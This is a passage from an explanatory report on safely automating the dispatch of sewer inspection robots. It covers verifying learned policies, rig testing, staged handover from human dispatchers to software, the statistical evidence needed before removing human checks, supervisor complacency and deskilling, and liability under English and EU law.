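*COOL-MC* applies this method to a learned policy for three bridges. Each bridge has a condition rating from 0 to 9, so there are 1,000 combinations of ratings, not counting the budget. For each bridge, the policy can choose no work, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement. The bridges share a budget of 10 units that refills every four years.

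The model is a Markov decision process, but once the policy fixes the action for every state, only chance determines what happens next. The software starts from the bridges' initial condition and builds only the states that the policy can reach. A program called Storm then calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Leaving out unreachable states saves a lot of computing, though a large network could still have too many states to check.

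The learned policy had a 3.5 percent chance of a safety violation over 20 years, although the lowest possible chance in the same model was 0 percent. Its average score during training might not have revealed this avoidable risk, because a policy can score well by saving money in most runs even if it fails badly in a few.

The analysis also showed that the policy's output was much more sensitive to inputs about bridge 1 than to those about the other two. The software measures this by calculating how strongly a small change in each input affects the output. The bridges are not identical, so some difference could be justified. But an engineer would want to check what the policy does when bridge 1 is sound and another bridge is close to failure.

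*COOL-MC* can help with such investigations by replacing one of the policy's actions with another wherever it occurs and recalculating the risk. It can also make an input less precise, for example by grouping similar condition ratings, to check whether the policy still works. A utility could use the same test to find out which sewer measurements need to be accurate.

The guarantee applies only to the model. The deterioration rates for the bridges were invented, so the 3.5 percent is not an estimate of the risk at any real bridge. In the sewer example, if a worn pipe actually had a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, the three-year risk would be 2.8 percent instead of 1.425 percent, though both calculations would be equally exact. The best possible result of 0 percent is another sign that the bridge model is simple, since no maintenance plan can make a real bridge perfectly safe.

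The model also assumes that every condition rating is correct. *COOL-MC* notes that inspectors can disagree by several points and that some corrosion is hard to see, but there were too few data to model these errors. This gap is even larger for sewers. In Braunschweig, inspectors gave about a fifth of the worst pipes too good a grade, and a policy that looked safe with perfect ratings could leave those pipes alone. A utility should repeat the check with a range of deterioration rates and realistic inspection errors, and should not use a policy that is safe only with the most favourable figures.

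### What pipe test rigs leave out

Engineers use test rigs to find out whether a robot will fit past a crooked joint, which a formal check of the policy can't show. On a rig, they can create a fault, repeat it and recover the robot easily if something goes wrong. The Pipebot Patrol team planned to test its robot in a controlled environment before putting it into a sewer, according to the Ofwat Innovation Fund's *October 2025* (2025).

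The Pipebots for Rising Mains project planned to do its first tests in the field but moved them to a rig, where the robot successfully entered and left the pipe, travelled along it and detected joints. The team left corners for the next phase. It also wanted to test its sensors on pipe dug up at Bretton in Wales, but high groundwater caused delays, so Thames Water supplied old pipe samples from its archive.

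University of Sheffield researchers had hoped to assess a pipe's condition from the sound already travelling through it. On visits to working mains, they found that the sound varied too much with the pumping and that some of it faded away, problems that a test rig might not have shown. They therefore designed a robot that produces its own sound.

Results from one pipe may not apply to another. Rising mains can be made of iron, asbestos cement or plastic, and the team began with iron mains 30 centimetres wide. Working mains also contain grit, rags, fat, stale sewage and corrosive gases. The team planned to reproduce as many of these conditions as possible on the rig in the second phase. By October 2025 it had built a prototype that was almost ready for large-scale rig tests. Trials in live mains were to follow in a third phase.

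Some conditions are hard to reproduce even on a good rig. Engineers can add grease to a pipe, but they may not have months to find out how it affects a robot's seals. They can raise the flow, but a rig a few dozen metres long won't reproduce a storm across a whole town. They also know where they put the obstacles, so they can easily choose settings that suit that layout. A separate team could prevent this by setting up the pipe and keeping the layout secret until the test is over.

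Most rig tests start when the robot enters the pipe, so they do not cover the decision to send it there. Engineers could connect the dispatch software to the rig and give it realistic alarms, including false ones. They should also give it an inaccurate map, because utilities' records are often wrong. If the map shows a 30-centimetre pipe where the rig has a 15-centimetre one, engineers can see whether the robot recognises the mistake and gets out.

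## How much live experience is needed before people stop checking each decision?

A robot that gets out of every awkward pipe on a test rig might still cause a flood once in several thousand trips, and no rig runs long enough to show it. That evidence has to come from working sewers. A utility can gather it fairly safely if people make the decisions at first and hand them over to the robot in stages. Gathering enough evidence takes months for common mistakes, but for the rarest and worst ones it could take longer than any utility would keep the same software.

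### Five stages

The first stage is shadow running, in which the software makes decisions on live data but nobody carries them out. The later stages give it more and more control:

| Stage | What happens | Evidence for moving on | Event that sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Staff dispatch as before, and the software only records its decisions | A full year of records, with an explanation for every serious disagreement | Engineers can't reconstruct why the software made a decision |
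| Advice only | Dispatchers see a recommendation but place any order themselves | Dispatchers find more blockages per trip with the advice than without it | Dispatchers do worse with the advice |
| Approval | The software prepares each order, and a person must approve it | 3,000 dispatches in a row without harm | A person approves an order that causes harm |
| Veto | The order takes effect after 15 minutes unless a person stops it | 30,000 dispatches in a row without harm | Harm, or a drill in which nobody stops a bad order in time |
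| Alone within limits | The software acts by itself, for example only in dry weather | – | Harm, a software update or conditions outside the limits |

The thresholds are examples, and a utility would have to justify its own in its safety case. Severn Trent's plan for its sewage treatment works starts at the advice stage, but the company's notice to suppliers sets no test for moving to full automation.

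Shadow running is most informative when the software and the dispatcher disagree. If only the software would have sent a robot, the utility can wait to see whether the sewer floods. If only the dispatcher sends a crew, the crew finds out whether the software missed a blockage. If both call for a visit, a dry street afterwards is weak evidence that the visit was needed, so the crew has to record what it found in the pipe.

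The software's own log also needs to be detailed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe an ideal log for driverless cars, which records the software version, inputs and conditions for every decision so that assessors can work out the type of each error. They show that a log without the types can support dangerously optimistic claims, even if the assessor tries to use it cautiously. At the costs in the single-alarm example, a log that recorded only "four errors" would not show whether they were four needless dispatches, which would waste £3,200, or four missed blockages, which could cause £80,000 of flooding.

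The record from the approval stage can also make the software look safer than it is, because a person may have rejected its worst orders. Before removing that person, the utility has to review the rejected orders and count those that would probably have caused harm.

### Thirty thousand trips and 59 collapses

A dispatch is harmful if, for example, the robot floods a property, breaks a pipe or contaminates drinking water. Suppose a utility wants 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 dispatch in 10,000 is harmful. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of n harmless dispatches in a row would be:

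(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5 percent when n is about 30,000, which takes four years at 20 dispatches a day. As a shortcut, n dispatches without harm support a claim that the rate is below 3/n. The 3,000 dispatches at the approval stage, which would take five months, therefore support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Missed dispatches are harder, because serious collapses are rare. To show with the same confidence that the system foresees at least 95 percent of them, it would have to foresee 59 in a row, the same number as in the test with inflatable plugs. Crews can plug 59 sewers in a few months, but a utility with five serious collapses a year would need 12 years. One failure makes either test much longer:

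| Claim | With no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 dispatch in 10,000 is harmful | 30,000 dispatches, or 4.1 years | 47,400 dispatches, or 6.5 years |
| The system foresees at least 95 percent of serious collapses | 59 collapses, or 11.8 years | 93 collapses, or 18.6 years |

Even these figures are optimistic if a utility extends the test after each failure, because each extension gives the system another chance to pass by luck. A good system can also fail the test, since one that predicts 98 percent of collapses has only a 30 percent chance of predicting 59 in a row.

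It may also be unclear what to count, since a pipe that a crew repairs in time never collapses. A large cavity behind the wall would be good evidence that the pipe was about to collapse, but many cases would be less clear.

### When the count has to start again

The calculation is valid only if each dispatch is an independent test, but 20 robots sent out on the same day share weather, software and perhaps a faulty map. In the worst case, 30,000 dispatches amount to only 1,500 independent tests, one for each day, which would show only that harm occurs on fewer than 1 day in 500.

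It also assumes that the system and the sewers stay the same. If the supplier retrains the model every three months, each version makes about 1,800 dispatches, enough to support a claim of 1 in 600. Sixteen such versions over four years cannot be treated as one long test, because any of them could have introduced a new fault.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount. The only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are removed first. In one military-style command and control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure rose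 less than fourfold.

A utility could freeze the model for four years, but it would then forgo improvements and perhaps security fixes. As a compromise, it could rerun the old decisions through each new version. If the new version changes only 200 of 30,000 decisions, engineers can examine those 200. This provides good evidence about situations the utility has already met, but not about new ones.

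### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how far a clean record can support a prediction. For someone with no other information about the software, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing, after a time t₀ without a failure, is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After four years without harm, the chance of one more harmless year is 80 percent, and the chance of four more is 50 percent.

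Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered much stricter requirements. Some aircraft systems must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. The calculation assumes that the chance of failure on each input is constant, and testing would take even longer if it varied.

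They make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. Software that receives ten inputs a second would need those million years of testing, but software that receives one input a day would need only 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A dispatch system making 20 decisions a day is also slow, and testing 30,000 decisions at a tenth of a second each would take 50 minutes.

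But someone has to know the right answer to every test, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking the answers can take much longer than running the software. For a sewer, the answers would have to come from a simulator. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, accept that cheap computing has made enormous simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method of judging the answers can be trusted.

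They also reject a single numerical limit on what testing can prove, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. This matters here because 1 in 10,000 is a modest target by aviation standards. Given enough time, a utility can reach it for harmful dispatches, but it probably can't do so alone for predicting collapses.

### Borrowing other people's evidence

Ten utilities using the same software could collect 30,000 dispatches in five months and observe 59 collapses in 14 months. Driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Kalra and Paddock, two RAND researchers, calculated that demonstrating a death rate of about one per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death, according to Strigini (2021). That is 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars.

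The main objection to pooling is that utilities differ. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Suppose nine utilities never have a harmful dispatch and the tenth, which has old, greasy sewers, has one in every 1,000. The pooled rate is 1 in 10,000, which looks acceptable, but the tenth utility would cause harm about every 50 days. Each utility should therefore see its own results beside the total. The pooled data must also come from one software version, used under similar limits. A fault in that version could affect all ten utilities at once.

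It is reasonable to give partial credit for experience gained elsewhere. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much a driverless car's winter record should count when it starts driving in summer. In their example, the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and wants to show that fewer than 1 traffic situation in 1,000 leads to a failure. A thousand failure-free situations in winter replace only about 120 in summer. With 200 failure-free summer situations, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence that the car meets the target from 84 to 90 percent, and more winter driving would add little.

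A utility could use this method to move from a town with difficult sewers to one with easier sewers. Using it to move in the other direction, or from dry weather to storms, would be much harder to justify. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also keep the software unchanged and leave updates to future work.

Knowledge of the design can count as evidence too. Zhao, Robu and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that this knowledge could bring substantial advantages if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. A simple program that blocks trips into pipes with no recorded gas zone might meet that condition because engineers can examine all of it, but a neural network probably wouldn't.

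A supplier's track record is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1) / (n + 2), gives a supplier whose last eight systems all met their targets a 90 percent chance of succeeding with the ninth. The remaining one-in-ten chance of an inadequate system is far too high for a good record to replace testing.

Aviation partly avoids the problem by expanding gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that when a new aircraft type enters service, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of flights by a small fleet. Safe flights in those months then support confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose a similar approach for driverless cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. A utility could begin with two robots in one district. But the residents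 of that district would bear the risk while there was still little evidence of safety, and a few harmless months might just be luck. The utility therefore needs good reasons to expect safety before the first trip.

### Does a supervisor help?

If the software alone can't be shown to be safe for years, having a person watch it in the meantime may work less well than hoped. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

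Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without practice and the operator gets control after something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge noted that people who ran industrial processes by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A supervisor who has to stop a robot within 15 minutes can't prepare this way.

Recent experiments with AI support much of this. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI gave advice. The participants had read that it was 96 percent accurate, but the researchers made it worse after every ten recordings:

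| Recordings | AI correct | Physicians with AI correct |
|---|---|---|
| First ten | 90% | 81% |
| Last ten | 0% | 58% |

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly whether they had noticed any changes, 37.5 percent said they had. Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which should have made them think independently, but this did not improve their results overall. On the last ten recordings, this group scored 52 percent, while the other half scored 65 percent.

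The physicians in the experiment corrected more than half the answers of an AI that was always wrong, but when they worked with a good AI, they did worse than the AI alone. A supervisor is therefore most useful when the software has failed badly, yet most of the participants did not recognise that situation. Sewer dispatchers might do better, since they can call a crew or look at nearby sensors, whereas the physicians had only a recording and a few facts about the patient. But dispatchers would have to stay alert for months, not just for 40 recordings.

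Other studies found similar weaknesses. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people working on difficult questions adopted the AI's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. Laziness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the work of AI agents but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A clearer display may not be enough, since the new display tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them more accurate.

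People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among L-like shapes. Only a tenth of the displays contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 extra displays and told them afterwards whether a T had been there. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage.

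A utility could plant bad orders, such as a trip into a pipe narrower than the robot, among the real ones and block the planted ones from taking effect. The planted orders would have to resemble the real mistakes, because in a later experiment with two target letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the extra displays. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer if someone artificially increases its failures, so the utility should reveal each planted order as soon as the person responds.

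### Do skills fade?

The best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, which resembles a sewer survey in that a person looks for defects using a camera moving along a tube. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. The study had no control group, so different patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the drop.

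Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They found no significant loss of skill. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it. But the uncertainty range includes a fall to about 23 percent, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

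In both studies the doctors continued to perform every examination. A dispatcher whose software acts alone would stop making decisions, and so would probably be at greater risk of losing skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought the most successful systems, which need human help least often, might require the greatest investment in training.

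According to Envirotech Online's *How to build trust in real-time sewer control* (2026), automation increasingly makes continuous small adjustments while operators keep control of strategy, exceptions and emergencies. Operators then don't have to monitor a screen for one bad order, and they have meaningful work, such as choosing which districts should get more robots. This division of work is sensible, but the article gives no data on how well it performs. Operators would also still need drills, because routine automation gives them the least practice in handling emergencies.

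### Approve every case or check a sample?

A person who takes two minutes to approve each of 20 dispatches a day will spend about 243 hours a year on 7,300 dispatches. In the same time, an auditor could spend 20 minutes on each of 730 dispatches chosen at random.

Suppose 1 order in 100 is wrong, and the approver accepts 61 percent of the wrong ones, as people did in the experiment with difficult questions. Approval would stop 28 of the 73 wrong orders. It would therefore prevent more harm than an audit after the event, which would stop none and examine only about seven.

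The audit gives a better measure of the error rate. If the auditor recognises all seven wrong orders, the utility can estimate that between 0.4 and 2 percent of its orders are wrong. It would estimate 0.4 percent from the approver's 28 rejections, which is less than half the true rate. A utility could require approval for trips that could do serious damage and audit the rest.

An audit can also cover decisions not to send a robot, which an approver never sees. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the value of such checks with a simulation of US benefit payments. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it by also doing ordinary reviews of other cases. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, the figures were 21 and 27. Ordinary reviews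 still helped because there were some kinds of error the AI could not detect.

For sewers, such an audit means lifting manhole covers where no alarm has sounded. In the single-alarm example, about 1 in 2,000 of these sewers is blocked, so 500 random visits a year would find about one blockage every four years. That is too few to measure the normal rate of misses. But if a sensor fault raised the rate to 1 in 100, the visits would almost certainly find at least one within the year.

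### Watching the system after release

Permission to act alone should last only as long as the evidence for it is valid. That evidence can become outdated when new housing changes the normal flow, sensors drift, or a supplier updates the software. Schlicker and colleagues argue that the organisations that use or supply an AI are better placed than busy individuals to detect such changes, because they can compare many cases at once.

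Needless dispatches give the quickest warning. Suppose one trip in 12 normally finds a blockage, so 560 trips over four weeks should find about 47. The utility could return the system to the approval stage whenever a four-week total is 33 or fewer. Chance alone would trigger this rule about once every three or four years. If the share of useful trips had halved, the rule would detect it within four weeks about 98 percent of the time.

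Missed faults take longer to appear. To find them, the utility should investigate every flood near a sensor that raised no alarm, and include the results of its random visits. It should also continue its scheduled camera surveys of large sewers, because a collapse that the software did not predict could be years away. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. For example, pumps that run a little longer each week may keep the sewage level normal while a rising main slowly blocks, so the utility should monitor the pumps' running time as well as the level.

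After any update, the system would return to shadow running, at least until the old and new versions had been compared on the same live data. The utility also has to monitor its staff, for example by recording how many planted errors they catch and how long they take to resume control in an unannounced drill.

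## Who is legally answerable for a wrong decision?

A dispatch system allowed to act alone will still sometimes cause damage. In England, the utility would probably have to compensate the people affected, and a court could convict it of polluting a stream even if nobody had been careless. The software's supplier might pay much less. No court appears to have decided a case about dispatch software acting without human approval, so these answers depend on older law about sewers, pollution and defective products.

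### Twelve flooded homes

Suppose a level sensor raises a false alarm and the software sends a robot without anyone's approval. The utility's map shows a pipe 30 centimetres wide, but one section is only 22.5 centimetres wide, and the robot gets stuck there. Sewage backs up behind it, floods twelve homes and runs into a stream. The total loss is £300,000: £20,000 for each home, £30,000 for the harm to the stream and £30,000 to recover the robot.

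Because the alarm was false, the sewer would not have flooded if the robot had stayed in the depot. If the sewer had already been blocked, the utility could argue that the homes would have flooded anyway.

The software can't pay damages or stand trial, because the law does not treat it as a person. English law offers these routes against the companies and people behind it:

| Claim or offence | Who could face it | Does it depend on fault? |
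|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | The utility | Carelessness is not always necessary, but the kind of harm must be foreseeable |
| Negligence | The utility or a supplier | Yes |
| Defective product | The robot's maker | No, but the product must be defective |
| Polluting the stream | The utility | No, though fault increases the fine |
| Exposing people to a health or safety risk | The utility | The utility must prove that it did what was reasonably practicable |
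| Personal liability for either offence | A director or manager | Yes: consent, connivance or neglect |

### Compensation in England

Home insurers would probably pay most of the householders first and then try to recover the money from the utility. Regulations also entitle customers to a payment when sewage floods their homes, usually without proof of fault, but this payment is capped far below £20,000. The householders or their insurers need a legal claim to recover the rest.

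Section 94 of the Water Industry Act 1991, set out in *Part IV Sewerage Services* (2015), requires a utility to "cleanse and maintain" its sewers so that its area is effectively drained. Householders can't sue for a breach of this duty, because under section 18 only the government or the regulator, Ofwat, can enforce it.

Peter Marcic lost his case against Thames Water because of that rule. His London property had flooded repeatedly because the company's sewers were too small. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that he could not use a claim in nuisance (unlawful interference with someone's use or enjoyment of their land) to make the company build bigger ones.

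The twelve householders have a better case because the utility put the robot in the pipe. The Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v United Utilities Water Ltd (No 2)* (2024). United Utilities has about 100 outfalls into the canal, and some release untreated sewage when the sewers exceed their capacity. Nobody suggested that the company had been negligent. Two lower courts had ruled that the canal's owner could not sue unless the company had been negligent or had deliberately done wrong, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

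The court reasoned that a utility is liable for a nuisance like anyone else unless Parliament has authorised the interference or granted immunity. Courts do not treat Parliament as having authorised harm that a utility could avoid while doing its job. More investment could have prevented the discharges, and under the 1991 Act, sewerage powers do not authorise releasing foul water into a watercourse. Marcic's case was different because Thames Water had not created the nuisance, and his claim depended on a duty to build a new sewer. The court did not overrule that decision, as Landmark Chambers' *Supreme Court decision in Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v United Utilities* (2024) notes.

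A robot jam can be avoided without building a new sewer. If a court decided that the 1991 Act had authorised the robot's trip, the householders might be able to claim under Schedule 12, which compensates people for damage caused by a utility's authorised acts. The UK Supreme Court thought it would be perverse to treat victims of unauthorised damage worse than victims of authorised damage.

The utility's best defence might come from *Northumbrian Water v Sir Robert McAlpine* (2014). A contractor's wet concrete had run through an old drain, unknown to the contractor, and blocked a public sewer. The Court of Appeal held that the contractor was not liable in nuisance for this isolated accident, because it had not been negligent and could not reasonably have foreseen the damage. But a utility could hardly argue that a jammed robot was unforeseeable if its own dispatch rule included a 1 percent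 chance of a jam.

Nuisance protects people with an interest in the land, such as owners and tenants, and does not cover personal injury. A lodger whose belongings were ruined, or anyone who became ill from the sewage, would probably have to prove negligence. They might show that the utility knew its maps were unreliable and never tested how the software handled a wrong pipe width. The employee on duty would be harder to blame because they had no decision to make.

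Compensation would be much simpler if the robot had burst a water main instead. With a few exceptions, section 209 of the 1991 Act makes a water company liable for damage from an escape of water from its pipes, "however caused". A utility that used the same robots in both networks would therefore owe compensation for a burst main whether or not it was at fault, while its liability for a blocked sewer could take years to settle.

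### When the software sends nobody

Now suppose that fat had blocked the sewer and the software had left the robot in the depot. The householders would be complaining that the utility failed to clear a blockage it did not create, which is much closer to a breach of section 94.

The householders might still succeed if the utility knew, or should have known, about the blockage and did not take reasonable steps. In *Dobson v Thames Water* (2007), a case about smells and mosquitoes from a sewage works, the High Court held that Marcic's defeat did not rule out every claim about negligent operation. A claim could proceed if it did not require the court to take over the regulator's decisions, such as those about major new works. A recorded alarm would help the householders, although the utility could dispute that it knew about a reading only a computer had received.

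English law may therefore make it easier to claim for harm caused by sending a robot than for harm caused by failing to send one. This could distort the dispatch decision if a utility counted only the damages it expected to pay. In the single-alarm example, a utility that expected to pay only half the losses from a missed blockage would not send the robot.

### The stream

The owners of the stream bed can also sue in nuisance or trespass. In the canal case, the Supreme Court accepted that an order to build expensive infrastructure might disrupt the regulator's control of investment and customers' bills, so a court could award damages instead. An order forbidding the utility to send robots without approval would cost far less, so a court might be more willing to grant one, especially if the utility had already had several floods.

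The utility could also be prosecuted over the discharge into the stream. Under the Environmental Permitting (England and Wales) Regulations 2016, it is an offence to cause sewage to enter a stream without a permit or in breach of one. The prosecutor does not have to prove negligence or intent. The regulations provide a defence for some emergency discharges made to protect human health, but it would not cover a discharge caused by the utility's own robot.

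Courts interpret "cause" broadly. In *Empress Car Company v National Rivers Authority* (1998), a stranger opened an unlocked tap on a company's oil tank, and the oil reached a river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction because vandalism of this kind was an ordinary fact of life. A utility would find it difficult to argue that its sewer robot's software, and not the utility itself, caused a spill. An unusually sophisticated cyberattack might be extraordinary enough to change the outcome.

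Fault matters more at sentencing. Under the sentencing guideline for environmental offences, the fine depends on whether the conduct was deliberate, reckless, negligent, or of low or no culpability, and on the harm and the organisation's turnover. A utility that ignored three earlier jams could expect a much larger fine than one whose first robot encountered a fault that nobody could have found.

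### Was a human check reasonably practicable?

Health and safety law puts much of the burden of proof on the utility. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. The offence is exposing people to a risk, so a utility can be convicted even if nobody becomes ill. Once the prosecutor has proved the risk, section 40 requires the utility to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

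A prosecutor might say that the utility should have had a person approve the robot's trips. At £30 an hour, the 243 hours a year that approval took in the earlier example would cost roughly £7,300, which would be worthwhile if it prevented one £300,000 flood every 40 years. But the utility could reply that an approver would have seen the same wrong map and approved the trip. A robot that measured the pipe and turned back when it narrowed would have been a more useful precaution, and the prosecutor could then ask why the utility had not bought one.

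Directors and managers can be personally guilty of the pollution or safety offence if the company committed it with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. A director who approved a well-tested system would face little risk of conviction, but the risk would be much higher for one who removed the approval step after engineers had warned about the maps. If someone died, prosecutors could consider corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross breach of duty and a substantial failure by senior management.

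### Whom can the utility sue?

The utility's main claim would be for breach of contract. It could sue the robot's maker if the maker had promised that the robot could reverse out of a 22.5-centimetre pipe. It could also sue the software supplier if the supplier had promised to check every pipe's width. But the supplier would point out that the software did check the width, and that the utility had provided the wrong figure.

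Even a successful claim might not cover much of the loss. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at a fixed sum, such as the annual fee. If the cap were £50,000, the utility would bear £250,000 of the £300,000 loss. Courts can disregard an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, but they are usually reluctant to release a large company from terms it negotiated. The utility usually could not pass on a criminal fine to the supplier either. Before signing, it should therefore settle who pays if the data are wrong, an update causes the failure, or the utility changes the software's limits.

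The householders could sue a manufacturer instead of the utility. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but householders must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The Act covers damage to private property above a £275 threshold. It defines a product as "any goods or electricity", according to Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026). A robot is clearly a product, but the robot in this example followed its instructions. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to English law, has said it is doubtful that the Act covers software alone, according to Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon*.

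The law may change. In October 2026 the Law Commission proposed that product liability should cover software and AI systems, however they are supplied (*Product liability*). It also proposed letting courts presume a defect in some cases where proof is exceptionally difficult, unless the producer shows otherwise. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year, so a flood in the near future would fall under the existing Act.

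The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, has also consulted on a legal statement about harm caused by AI. The draft covers negligence as well as the 1987 Act, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. The statement could guide a judge but would not create a new right to compensation.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover sewers?

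If the same flood happened in the European Union, national law would largely determine whether the utility had to compensate the householders. The European Commission proposed common rules to make fault-based claims over AI easier but withdrew them in 2025. EU law covers in more detail how companies design the system and when its producer is liable.

The AI Act imposes its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list includes AI intended for use as a safety component in "the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity". The list does not mention sewers, which carry water away rather than supply it. Other EU laws, including the 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities, list drinking water and wastewater as separate sectors, so lawmakers had an established term they could have used to include sewers. Software that dispatches robots only to sewers is therefore probably outside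 this category.

Software that also covers water mains could be covered, but only if it is a safety component. The Act's definition of that term includes a component whose failure endangers people or property. Its introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. One example it gives is a system for monitoring water pressure.

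A program that detects a sudden loss of pressure and sends a robot to prevent a burst could easily fit that description, but one that schedules routine inspections over five years probably would not, because a late inspection endangers people only indirectly. Much depends on the purpose the supplier states in its instructions and marketing. A supplier that sold its software as protection against bursts could find it hard to argue later that the software was only a planning tool.

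The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws. Once they apply, the supplier of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, test its accuracy, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight.

The Act requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, override it and, where appropriate, stop it, but it does not require a person to approve every decision. For a dispatch system, a stop button could prevent further trips, but it would not retrieve a robot already out of radio range.

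### Rules for the robot

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers the robot itself. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop it remotely or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate if this function is inactive.

This rule suits a warehouse robot better than one 50 metres into a sewer. An untethered robot that regularly lost contact might not comply, unless its maker could show that the requirement was not relevant. A cable or relays would make compliance easier. The regulation also requires an independent body to assess certain machine-learning components that perform safety functions, such as software that keeps a machine from injuring people. Software that only chooses which pipe to inspect would probably not count.

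### Software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive would help the twelve householders most. It is due to apply from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, even when it is a cloud service, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The householders could sue the software's producer without proving that it had been careless, but they would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

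The directive makes such proof easier. A court can order the producer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the software was defective if the producer refuses. It can also presume that the software was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the householders have shown that their explanation is likely. The producer can try to disprove what the court has presumed.

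The producer could still argue that the software worked correctly but was given a wrong map. The householders could answer that utilities' maps are notoriously unreliable, so software that relies on them completely is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The householders' argument seems stronger if a simple check would have revealed the narrow section.

Producers also can't avoid liability just because a fault arrived in an update. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the producer's liability if the attack exploited a vulnerability that made the product defective. A utility that develops dispatch software for its own use can itself be the manufacturer.

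However, the directive covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software that a utility bought in November 2026 would stay under the old rules, unless a later update changed it so substantially that it became a new product. Legal 500 also notes that only natural persons can claim, so the utility could not use the directive to recover the cost of the robot. The directive also does not cover compensation for damage to the polluted stream itself.

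### The United States: strict about the stream

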